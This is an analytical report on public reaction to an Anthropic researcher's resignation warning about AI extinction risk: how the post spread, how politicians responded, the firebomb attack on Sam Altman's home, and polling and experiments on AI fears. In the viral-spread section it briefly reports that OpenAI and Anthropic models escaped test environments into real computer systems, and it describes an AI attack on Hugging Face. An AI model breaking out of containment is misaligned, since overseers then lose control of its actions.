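By the afternoon of 9 September, less than a day after the announcement, the Associated Press had reported that Coxon's posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). However, X counts views, not people, and one person can produce several views. Forlini gave a figure of over 150 million by the next afternoon, and paddo gave 169 million on 13 September.

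Growth slowed quickly. The post gained roughly 50 million views in the day or so between the first two reports. Over the next three days, it gained at most 19 million, or six or seven million a day. These figures are rounded and come from different writers, some of whom may have meant the first post and others the whole thread, but most of the views clearly came in the first 48 hours.

The billionaire investor Bill Ackman shared the post early and called it worrying. TRT Haber also lists the political commentator Krystal Ball and the journalist Alex Berenson, who called for a global commission on AI's risks. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini, who reports on AI, was surprised when the post came up in a group chat with journalists who cover other subjects. An arts reporter asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

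Coxon had prepared for publicity. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and interviews with Axios, Time and Wired followed. He had a Wikipedia article by the next day. He told Wired that he might now make "independent commentary" similar to "AI 2027", which would turn him from a laboratory employee into a creator.

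Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, promoted the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill for oversight of advanced models. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that David Sacks wanted Anthropic's stock market listing paused until someone had investigated the claims.

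Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the post as part of a "doom loop". His department was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who has long criticised the industry's claims, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill every human. He did regard cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks.

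The post gave politicians a reason to speak, but their reaction doesn't show that it changed their minds. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month, but Sanders had already appeared with Jeffrey Ladish in a viral video about superhuman AI, which The Philadelphia Inquirer mentioned in April. Cruz's vivid remark didn't commit him to voting for anything.

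### Why this post travelled

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had been saying much the same since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year to speak freely about the risk. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril".

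| Post | Date | Reported views |
|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Sharma's resignation from Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Shumer's essay about jobs | February 2026 | 33 million |
| Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | September 2026 | over 150 million in about 48 hours |

The figures for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg. Coxon's insider status can't explain the gap, because Leike and Sharma were insiders too and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. It may still have helped, since a stranger posting the same sentences would have had no private conversations to report.

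Support from colleagues is a more likely explanation. Axios wrote that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it, and Lichtenberg also describes the public support as new. Hubinger still held a senior post at Anthropic, so readers couldn't dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Some took Hubinger's reply for a marketing ploy, but that argument probably spread the story further.

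However, in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter on slowing AI development. Some of them were more senior than Hubinger. The signatories asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, a much less alarming phrase than "kill all humans". Support from colleagues may attract a large audience only when they express it bluntly.

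The order of events is also unclear. Hubinger and Marks replied the same night Coxon posted, possibly because the post was already spreading. An hourly record of views, marked with the times of the replies, would show whether growth sped up after Hubinger replied.

Coxon credited timing. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Forlini also thinks the attack on Hugging Face gave people a concrete example of AI going rogue. Leike and Sharma resigned before these incidents and Coxon after them, which fits this explanation. But the July letter also came after an escape, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in a blog post days before Coxon resigned. The incidents may have made people more willing to listen, but they don't explain why people listened to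 Coxon in particular.

Lichtenberg himself explains this by saying that people were already angry about AI for other reasons. He cites polling that shows opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was good, and 77% worried about rising electricity prices. On this account, Hinton's warning in 2023 had no public backlash to build on.

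Shumer's essay makes this harder to accept as the main cause. It got 33 million views in the same month that Sharma's resignation got about one million, so X already had a huge audience for alarming posts about AI. That audience may have cared about jobs rather than the end of the world, or the way the two men wrote may explain the difference. People who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bill may also enjoy sharing a post that makes AI companies look reckless, without necessarily believing that AI could kill them.

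Chance and X's ranking system could explain much of the rest. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A cascade can start with something as minor as which large account shares a post first, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience therefore doesn't make him more credible than Sharma. Testing this explanation would require X's records of how often it recommended the post to people who followed neither Coxon nor anyone who shared it.

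Most likely, several of these explanations apply together. The summer's incidents and the anger at AI companies probably enlarged the potential audience, and Hubinger's blunt reply gave reporters a stronger story. Luck and ranking could then have spread an already widely read post much further. Since all of this happened at once, it is impossible to tell from a single success how much each factor contributed. A campaign group that copied Coxon, and even arranged for colleagues to speak up, might still get only the one million views that Sharma got.

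### From September to November

On 13 September paddo reported that Dario Amodei had said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei had also published a plan for the industry, which paddo describes as a plan to keep building. Coxon and Amodei therefore agreed about much of the danger but disagreed about whether a company that believes in it should keep building AI.

The same tension came up on 22 November, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted his own warning on X, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. He was responding to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said he believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Wang took the proof as evidence that machines were overtaking the best human experts. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described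 the proof as unverified.

Wang wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that AI was no longer held back by its intelligence but by gaps in specialist know-how, experiments and what he called plumbing. He found it hard to imagine people controlling a system that could improve itself without limits, or one a thousand times more capable than they are. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his objection to a "handover" of society to AI. He called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and wanted the industry to leave its "default path".

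Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the main point but noticed that Wang hadn't offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to step in. In a separate post, Wang defended Meta's record, saying it had delayed its Muse model for months over safety. He added that Mark Zuckerberg wanted every laboratory, including Meta, to spend most of its computing power on serving customers rather than on self-improving AI. This commitment is more specific than anything in the original post, but it would still let Meta continue research on self-improving AI.

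Sanders called Wang's post "scary stuff" and repeated his demand for a ban. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, said that Congress couldn't wait until 2027. The day before, people had marched in London against the risk of human extinction from AI.

Ten weeks after Coxon resigned, a technology executive could still make news by warning about loss of control, and some politicians were still asking for the law they had wanted in September. This doesn't show that the public paid attention throughout. Wang's post followed a startling mathematical claim, so it may have revived interest that had faded. Protesters and members of Congress who work on AI also aren't typical of the people who saw Coxon's post. Daily counts of searches and news stories from September to November would show whether attention lasted or came in two separate bursts, but nobody seems to have published them.

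### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. No one was hurt at either place.

Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama threw the device, struck the glass doors of the headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found him carrying incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a document, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm. California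 prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard, and one of attempted arson. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison.

He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. No court had tried him by then, so legally, even his part in the attack remained an allegation.

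The two sides mainly disagree about what he intended. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best" and said the damage seemed limited to a gate, according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. She blamed an acute mental health crisis for his actions. In Associated Press' *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026), his parents say he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun having mental health problems. By July, Ward was describing his condition during the attack as acute psychosis.

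The document is the strongest evidence about motive. Prosecutors say its first part, "Your Last Warning", argued against AI, called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. Its author wrote about humanity's "impending extinction" and admitted trying to kill Altman. The suspect allegedly emailed a version to his former college that day. If the document is his, fear of extinction was part of his stated reason for acting. Planning the attack in writing wouldn't rule out psychosis, since people can carry out elaborate plans while very ill.

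The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press quoted him without that condition, so readers may have thought he had already decided to do so.

### Who gets the blame

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". His claim seems to get some support from a Philadelphia Inquirer report that a Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But that doesn't prove that he ran the account, or that the book changed what he believed or did.

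His interest in the subject also seems to predate the book, which came out seven months before the attack. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, said he had joined its Discord forum about two years before the attack. He had therefore been in touch with campaigners before most of the paid videos and creator fellowships existed, though later material could still have made him more extreme.

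PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but the group described one as "ambiguous". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, condemned "violence and intimidation of any kind". Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports both responses. Both groups had an interest in distancing themselves from the attack, as OpenAI had in blaming its critics. Ward later said that her client had publicly supported peaceful ways of dealing with AI's danger to humanity, according to Associated Press' *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*.

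Altman was more careful than Lehane. Within hours he published a photograph of his husband and child in the hope that it would discourage the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He had himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so someone could have picked up the idea that AI might cause human extinction from OpenAI's chief executive without watching a campaign video.

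Lehane's accusation combines two claims that need different evidence: that warnings made Moreno-Gama violent, and that they led him to target Altman when something else had made him violent. The document gives some support to the second, because a man who feared extinction from AI allegedly chose the head of an AI company. It contains very little evidence for or against the first. A man in a psychotic crisis who had never heard of superintelligence might have attacked someone else over a different grievance, or might have attacked nobody.

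One attacker is too few to calculate a rate. Tens of millions of people have probably come across a warning about AI and extinction, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Violence is therefore a very rare response, but the warnings could still double a tiny risk without anyone noticing. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to compare many attacks and threats against executives, inside and outside the AI industry, and find out what the attackers had read and when. They would also need to know how common the same reading was among similar people who did not attack or threaten anyone.

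A trial could answer narrower questions, such as whether Moreno-Gama wrote the document, when he began to plan and how ill he was. Investigators could also trace how his messages changed over two years and whether particular posts preceded the change. A message in which he named a video or an article as his reason for choosing Altman would support Lehane's claim much better than a Substack post about a book.

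## Opinion polls: what the public believes about AI catastrophe

Jacob Coxon's resignation post got more than 150 million views, but only a survey of the whole population can show how many people share his fear. In polls from September and October 2026, between 33% and 73% of American adults expressed some form of that fear. The pollsters asked different questions, which probably explains most of the gap.

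### Concern about extinction and loss of control

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about the possibility that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 people from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

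Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, asking how big the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% thought the risk very small, 7% saw none and 15% gave no answer, according to the Russian news agency Interfax.

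The lowest figure comes from an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of adults in the poll saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI.

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo News about the risks of AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that more of them thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control (63%) than thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity (53%). These answers are consistent, because people could lose control of AI and survive.

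The longest series on extinction also comes from YouGov, which asks how concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed in YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% in a YouGov poll of 1,989 people that November and 39% in YouGov (2024). Concern thus fell for at least a year after the 2023 statement on extinction put the subject in the headlines. It rose between March 2025 and a later YouGov poll that year.

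### How the wording changes the answer

Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and ABC that the risk isn't high. Quinnipiac asked only whether AI could "potentially threaten" survival, and it is easy to agree that it could.

According to one commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the word "concerned" in YouGov's question is also ambiguous. Some respondents may report how worried they are, taking into account how unlikely they think extinction is, while others may report how bad it would be. Nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be terrible, so the second reading raises the reported level of concern.

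Questions that ask people to agree with a statement tend to produce even larger majorities. In August 2023, YouGov polled registered voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stricter regulation of AI. Seventy percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, a proposition worded almost identically to that year's statement on extinction. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans in the poll also believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, particularly on subjects they haven't thought about. Respondents also didn't have to say what they would give up to make reducing the risk a priority.

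Early in 2026, YouGov asked the same question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% of Americans said they were concerned that it would cause the end of the human race. That is close to the earlier results for AI, although "a technology" also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Respondents seem to be giving a general impression of how frightening the subject is, since people who worked out the risks carefully should be noticeably more worried about the broader category.

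Fewer people usually choose each danger when a poll limits the number of answers. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. When an earlier YouGov poll asked about each danger separately, about 70% of people were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. The 2025 figure for nuclear war is about 15 points lower partly because the poll asked about likelihood instead of concern, and partly because people could choose only three dangers.

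News reports can add to the confusion. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says below its headline that about two-thirds of Politico's respondents "warn of moderate risk". Only 26% chose "moderate", and the total reaches 63% when it includes those who chose "significant" or "almost certainly".

### Words in place of probabilities

Pollsters rarely ask the public for a numerical p(doom), and the answers are hard to interpret. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in the 1990s that many people who say "50%" when asked for a probability mean that they have no idea. An average of public estimates would mix these answers with real forecasts.

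Verbal scales avoid this problem but are hard to interpret. A "moderate" risk might mean 40% for rain but 1% for a plane crash, which would be enough to ground an airline. Politico's 26% therefore can't be compared with the 10% median from AI Impacts' survey of researchers. Pollsters also tend not to specify a time frame. In a YouGov poll, 51% of the public said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, so some of those who expect AI to destroy humanity may be thinking of the distant future rather than the decade Hinton and Hubinger were talking about.

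Some of the 17% who told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity may have answered without much thought, so the figure is hard to take at face value. When Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked volunteers in an online survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes. Politico's share was 17% among both Republican and Democratic voters, although Democrats were more likely to choose "significant". Careless answers would produce an even split, but so could a sincere belief unrelated to party.

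SmarterArticles describes it as puzzling that people use a technology they think could destroy humanity. Many people must do so, since 85% of those in the Yahoo News poll who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because a person who stops using chatbots loses a useful tool without making extinction any less likely. Someone who fears climate change may still drive to work for the same reason. Supporting a law would be a better sign of belief, since a law could change what companies do.

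### Slowing down, pausing and banning

Support for slowing AI development is broad, but support for stopping it depends on what other options a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing to reduce the risks and continuing for the benefits, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose continuing and 22% were undecided. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but not to stop it. When pollsters offer only a pause or continuing, many people who would prefer a slowdown have to choose one of the two or say they don't know.

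Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Asked to choose between safety and international competition, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries. Build American AI's advertisements, which present Chinese AI as a reason to hurry, therefore conflict with the view of a large majority.

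The Bulgarian site Actualno.com reports that in October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

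None of these results shows public support for a permanent ban on superintelligence, though campaign groups have paid for polls that come closer. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed British adults for ControlAI, and 60% supported a ban on AI "smarter than humans". That autumn, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% thought developers should either wait to build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable or never build it. The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing.

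These two polls deserve more suspicion than the others because a sponsor chooses the questions and can decide not to publish unwelcome results. An industry group could bias a poll the other way by asking whether America should stop while China continues. But the main polls of September and October, run by news organisations and universities, also found far more support for slowing down than for speeding up. Campaigners therefore didn't create that preference by paying for favourable questions, though their polls are weaker evidence that people want the specific ban they propose.

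### The balance of hope and worry

General questions about AI cover jobs, schools, scams and medicine as well as extinction. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June and asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The Economist commissions regular YouGov polls, including one in March (YouGov, 2026) and another described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). University of Pennsylvania researchers asked about the next decade (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*).

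| Poll in 2026 | Question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October (The Pulse of NH) | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | 42% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm or more good in daily life? | 53% | 34% |
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% |
| Economist/YouGov, May (Tech Newsday) | Pessimistic or optimistic about the effects on society? | 51% | 25% |
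| Economist/YouGov, March (YouGov) | Negative or positive effects on society? | 47% | 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, before September | Negative or positive for the country over ten years? | 42% | 17% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September (The Straits Times) | Negative or positive impact on society? | 39% | 11% |

Pessimists outnumber optimists in every row, but the size of each group varies a great deal. The first and last rows show how much the results depend on whether people can avoid choosing. Ipsos carried out both polls within a few weeks of each other. Nearly everyone in the ABC poll picked good or bad, while half the respondents in the Reuters poll weren't sure or didn't answer, and the share with a positive view was about a quarter of ABC's. A large part of the public apparently has no firm opinion and gives one only when a pollster requires it, and such answers can change easily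 from one poll to the next.

The largest increase in worry came before most creators covered the subject. Pew found that 37% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Opinion varied more in surveys by the polling firm Gallup and Bentley University, in which the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). On both measures, Americans were about as negative in 2026 as in 2023.

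That is evidence that two years of sponsored videos and fellowships had not made the public much more worried by the summer of 2026. It doesn't rule out an effect on belief in extinction from AI, because someone can start to fear superintelligence without becoming more worried about AI in daily life.

### AI's place among other problems

The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland found that they ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI. They also ranked AI as a whole low on their list of problems. Seismic did not want to make the issue look unimportant, but low public concern strengthens the case for hiring its marketing specialists. Seismic also tested 18 messages for their effect on audiences.

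Extinction still came last in October 2026, after a summer of incidents and a month of warnings. In the ABC poll, the share of people who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for extinction. They were rating likelihood, however, and a one-in-three chance of extinction would matter far more than certain job losses. The order therefore doesn't necessarily show which dangers they would want a government to deal with first.

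When people rate each issue separately, they tend to call everything important. Most people in the AP-NORC poll gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, limiting environmental damage and growing the American economy. About half gave high importance to technological innovation, and slightly fewer did so for competition with China. A government can't put all of these first, so Seismic's ranking is a better guide to how people might vote.

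The threat people imagine may also differ from the one campaigners describe. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents, the threat at issue in the argument about superintelligence. Someone who fears terrorists with AI could reasonably want tighter security but would have less reason to support a ban on self-improving systems.

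Stated concern about a problem can have little effect on how people vote. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, another commenter noted that many people express grave fears about climate change, yet European green parties have had no matching surge in votes. Voters may trust other parties to deal with climate change or care more about their heating bills.

AI's rank may have risen since Seismic's survey. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) notes that candidates in the midterm elections were debating data centres, regulation and jobs. A new survey with Seismic's questions would show whether this attention had raised concern about extinction, or mostly about electricity prices and employment.

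### Who worries most

In August 2023, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to think AI could someday threaten humanity, but their views have since diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In ABC's October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

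Pew found similar changes, but they cancelled out in its national figure, which stayed steady. From 2023 to 2026, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 46% to 56%, while the share of Republicans fell from 59% to 49%. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose by 18 points, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14. Donald Trump's support for rapid AI development is an obvious explanation, since voters often adopt the views of their party's leaders, but Pew didn't test it. A warning that reached and persuaded both parties equally would not have produced this pattern.

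Young adults used to be less worried than their elders. Pew found that 55% of adults under 30 were mainly concerned by June 2026, the first majority in that age group. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) also reports that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people 40 and over. Semafor reports that nearly half of 18- to 29-year-olds in Gallup's survey thought AI did more harm than good.

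Worries about jobs could easily have made young people more negative about AI, even without any videos about superintelligence. Young people are starting careers in the jobs that AI seems most likely to affect, and the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Creators may also have contributed, since young people get more of their news from them than older people do.

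Women are generally more wary of AI than men are. In a 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 American adults, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to benefit the country over the next 20 years. Income seems to matter less. In ABC's October poll, similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of AI increasing inequality, and most people at each level saw a high risk of large job losses.

People who use AI are more worried about it than non-users on some questions and less worried on others. In YouGov's earlier poll on the causes of extinction, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. But when YouGov asked about AI's overall effect on society in March 2026, 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects, an unusually high share. Regular use may make AI seem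 both more powerful and more useful. The two polls are also years apart, and the mix of people who use AI has changed since the first.

Politico's pollster surveyed 12,407 adults in six countries in mid-September. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* gives figures of 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France, 47.7% for the United States and 45.1% for Germany. It describes these as the shares of people who see a risk, but they are probably the shares who wanted a pause, since the American figure matches the 48% who did. Spain was the most favourable to AI, with 39.8% for continuing development.

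Attitudes differ much more outside North America and Europe. In a 25-country survey that Pew published in October 2025, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans. South Koreans use plenty of technology, so unfamiliarity with it probably doesn't explain the difference. Findings about American audiences may therefore be of little use to a campaign group trying to predict how South Koreans would respond to a warning.

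The gap between the public and AI experts is larger than most of the differences within the public. In 2024, Pew also surveyed about 1,000 American experts, and 56% expected AI to benefit the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet about half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Different experts answered the two surveys, but the results are compatible, since a researcher can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still see a serious chance of catastrophe. Nobody has asked the public about the risk of catastrophe in terms that allow a fair comparison with experts.

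### Before and after 8 September

Two polls can differ even if nobody has changed their mind, because each one interviews different people. For two simple random samples, about 95% of the differences caused by chance alone fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

Here p is the share of people who give a particular answer, and n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes. If p is 50% and each poll has 1,000 people, the formula gives 1.96 × √0.0005, or about 0.044, so a change of less than about 4.4 percentage points is within sampling error.

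Real polls are less precise because pollsters give some answers more weight to make the sample resemble the population. Quinnipiac's poll of 1,202 people has a reported margin of error of 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 for a simple random sample of the same size. Two such polls would need to differ by about five points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparisons within one party or age group require a larger difference because they rely on only a few hundred people.

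The Reuters/Ipsos poll gives the closest before-and-after comparison for Coxon's resignation. In August, 36% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. On 17–20 September, 39% did, the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos first asked in March. If both samples had about 1,277 people, chance could produce a difference of up to about 3.8 points, so the increase could be real or due to chance.

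Quinnipiac describes its figures on harm and good as "little changed" between March and late September, a period that included both the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's post. The share of people who think AI is moving too fast was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May and 64% in an AP-NORC poll in October. The two organisations used different samples and possibly different wording, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the public relaxed, but it doesn't support claims of a surge in concern either.

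YouGov reported a larger shift in opinion. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports growing worry in Britain at the time of the warnings. On balance, opinion probably became somewhat more negative in September, but the change in overall attitudes looks small compared with the 14-point jump Pew recorded between 2022 and 2023.

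Belief in extinction could have moved more than these general attitudes. Differences in wording could account for much of the gap between the 39% in YouGov's 2024 poll and Quinnipiac's 73%. Pollsters could measure any change much better by asking large samples YouGov's question about the end of the human race in the weeks just before and just after 8 September. With large enough samples, even a three-point change can be meaningful. YouGov's figure fell from 46% to 43% during 2023, which was slightly more than chance would usually produce because the April sample was unusually large.

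*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) appeared on 29 October, seven weeks after Coxon's post. Pew had done the interviews in June, so the 60% who were uncomfortable with AI handling diagnoses and treatments were not reacting to him.

### What creators can take credit for

A clear rise after 8 September would not show that creators had caused it. Television networks and newspapers also covered Coxon's post and the responses to it, while the attack on Hugging Face and arguments about data centres and jobs were still in the news. A national poll records only the combined result, so it can't separate the effect of a TikTok video from that of an evening news bulletin. Many creators were also reacting to the same news.

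None of the pollsters seems to have asked people where they heard about the risk. Reuters and Ipsos came closest, finding that 69% of Americans had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Those people could have followed it through a creator, a newspaper or a colleague.

Asking people would not settle the matter, because they forget where they first heard things and tend to name the sources they like. Repeat interviews could do better. Pew uses a standing panel, so it could go back to the people who answered in June, ask what they had watched since and see whose views had changed. Even then, someone who follows three creators who talk about AI was probably already interested in the subject, and may have read about Coxon in several other places.

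## Experiments: what warnings do to beliefs

Polls can't show whether warnings make people worry about AI, even when warnings and worry seem to go together. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, a survey study, found that participants had doubts about AI science consistent with the media's growing focus on its dangers, but it doesn't settle whether the coverage caused them.

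Random assignment, which Upworthy used to test its headlines, can answer that question. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 2,000 people, show a warning to everyone who gets heads and then ask all of them the same question. Each group will contain roughly the same number of pessimists, programmers and keen YouTube viewers, and both will have lived through the same week's news. The effect of the warning is then easy to estimate:

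effect = average answer with the warning − average answer without it

A view count can't show whether a warning changed viewers' beliefs because there is no comparison group. Random assignment doesn't make an experiment's participants typical of the public.

### Five headlines and the distraction hypothesis

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used this method to test the "distraction hypothesis", the critics' claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They publicly recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data (preregistration), so readers can check whether they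 changed their predictions to suit the results.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about either existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

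The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31 points, or about 3% of that distance. This smaller rise was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

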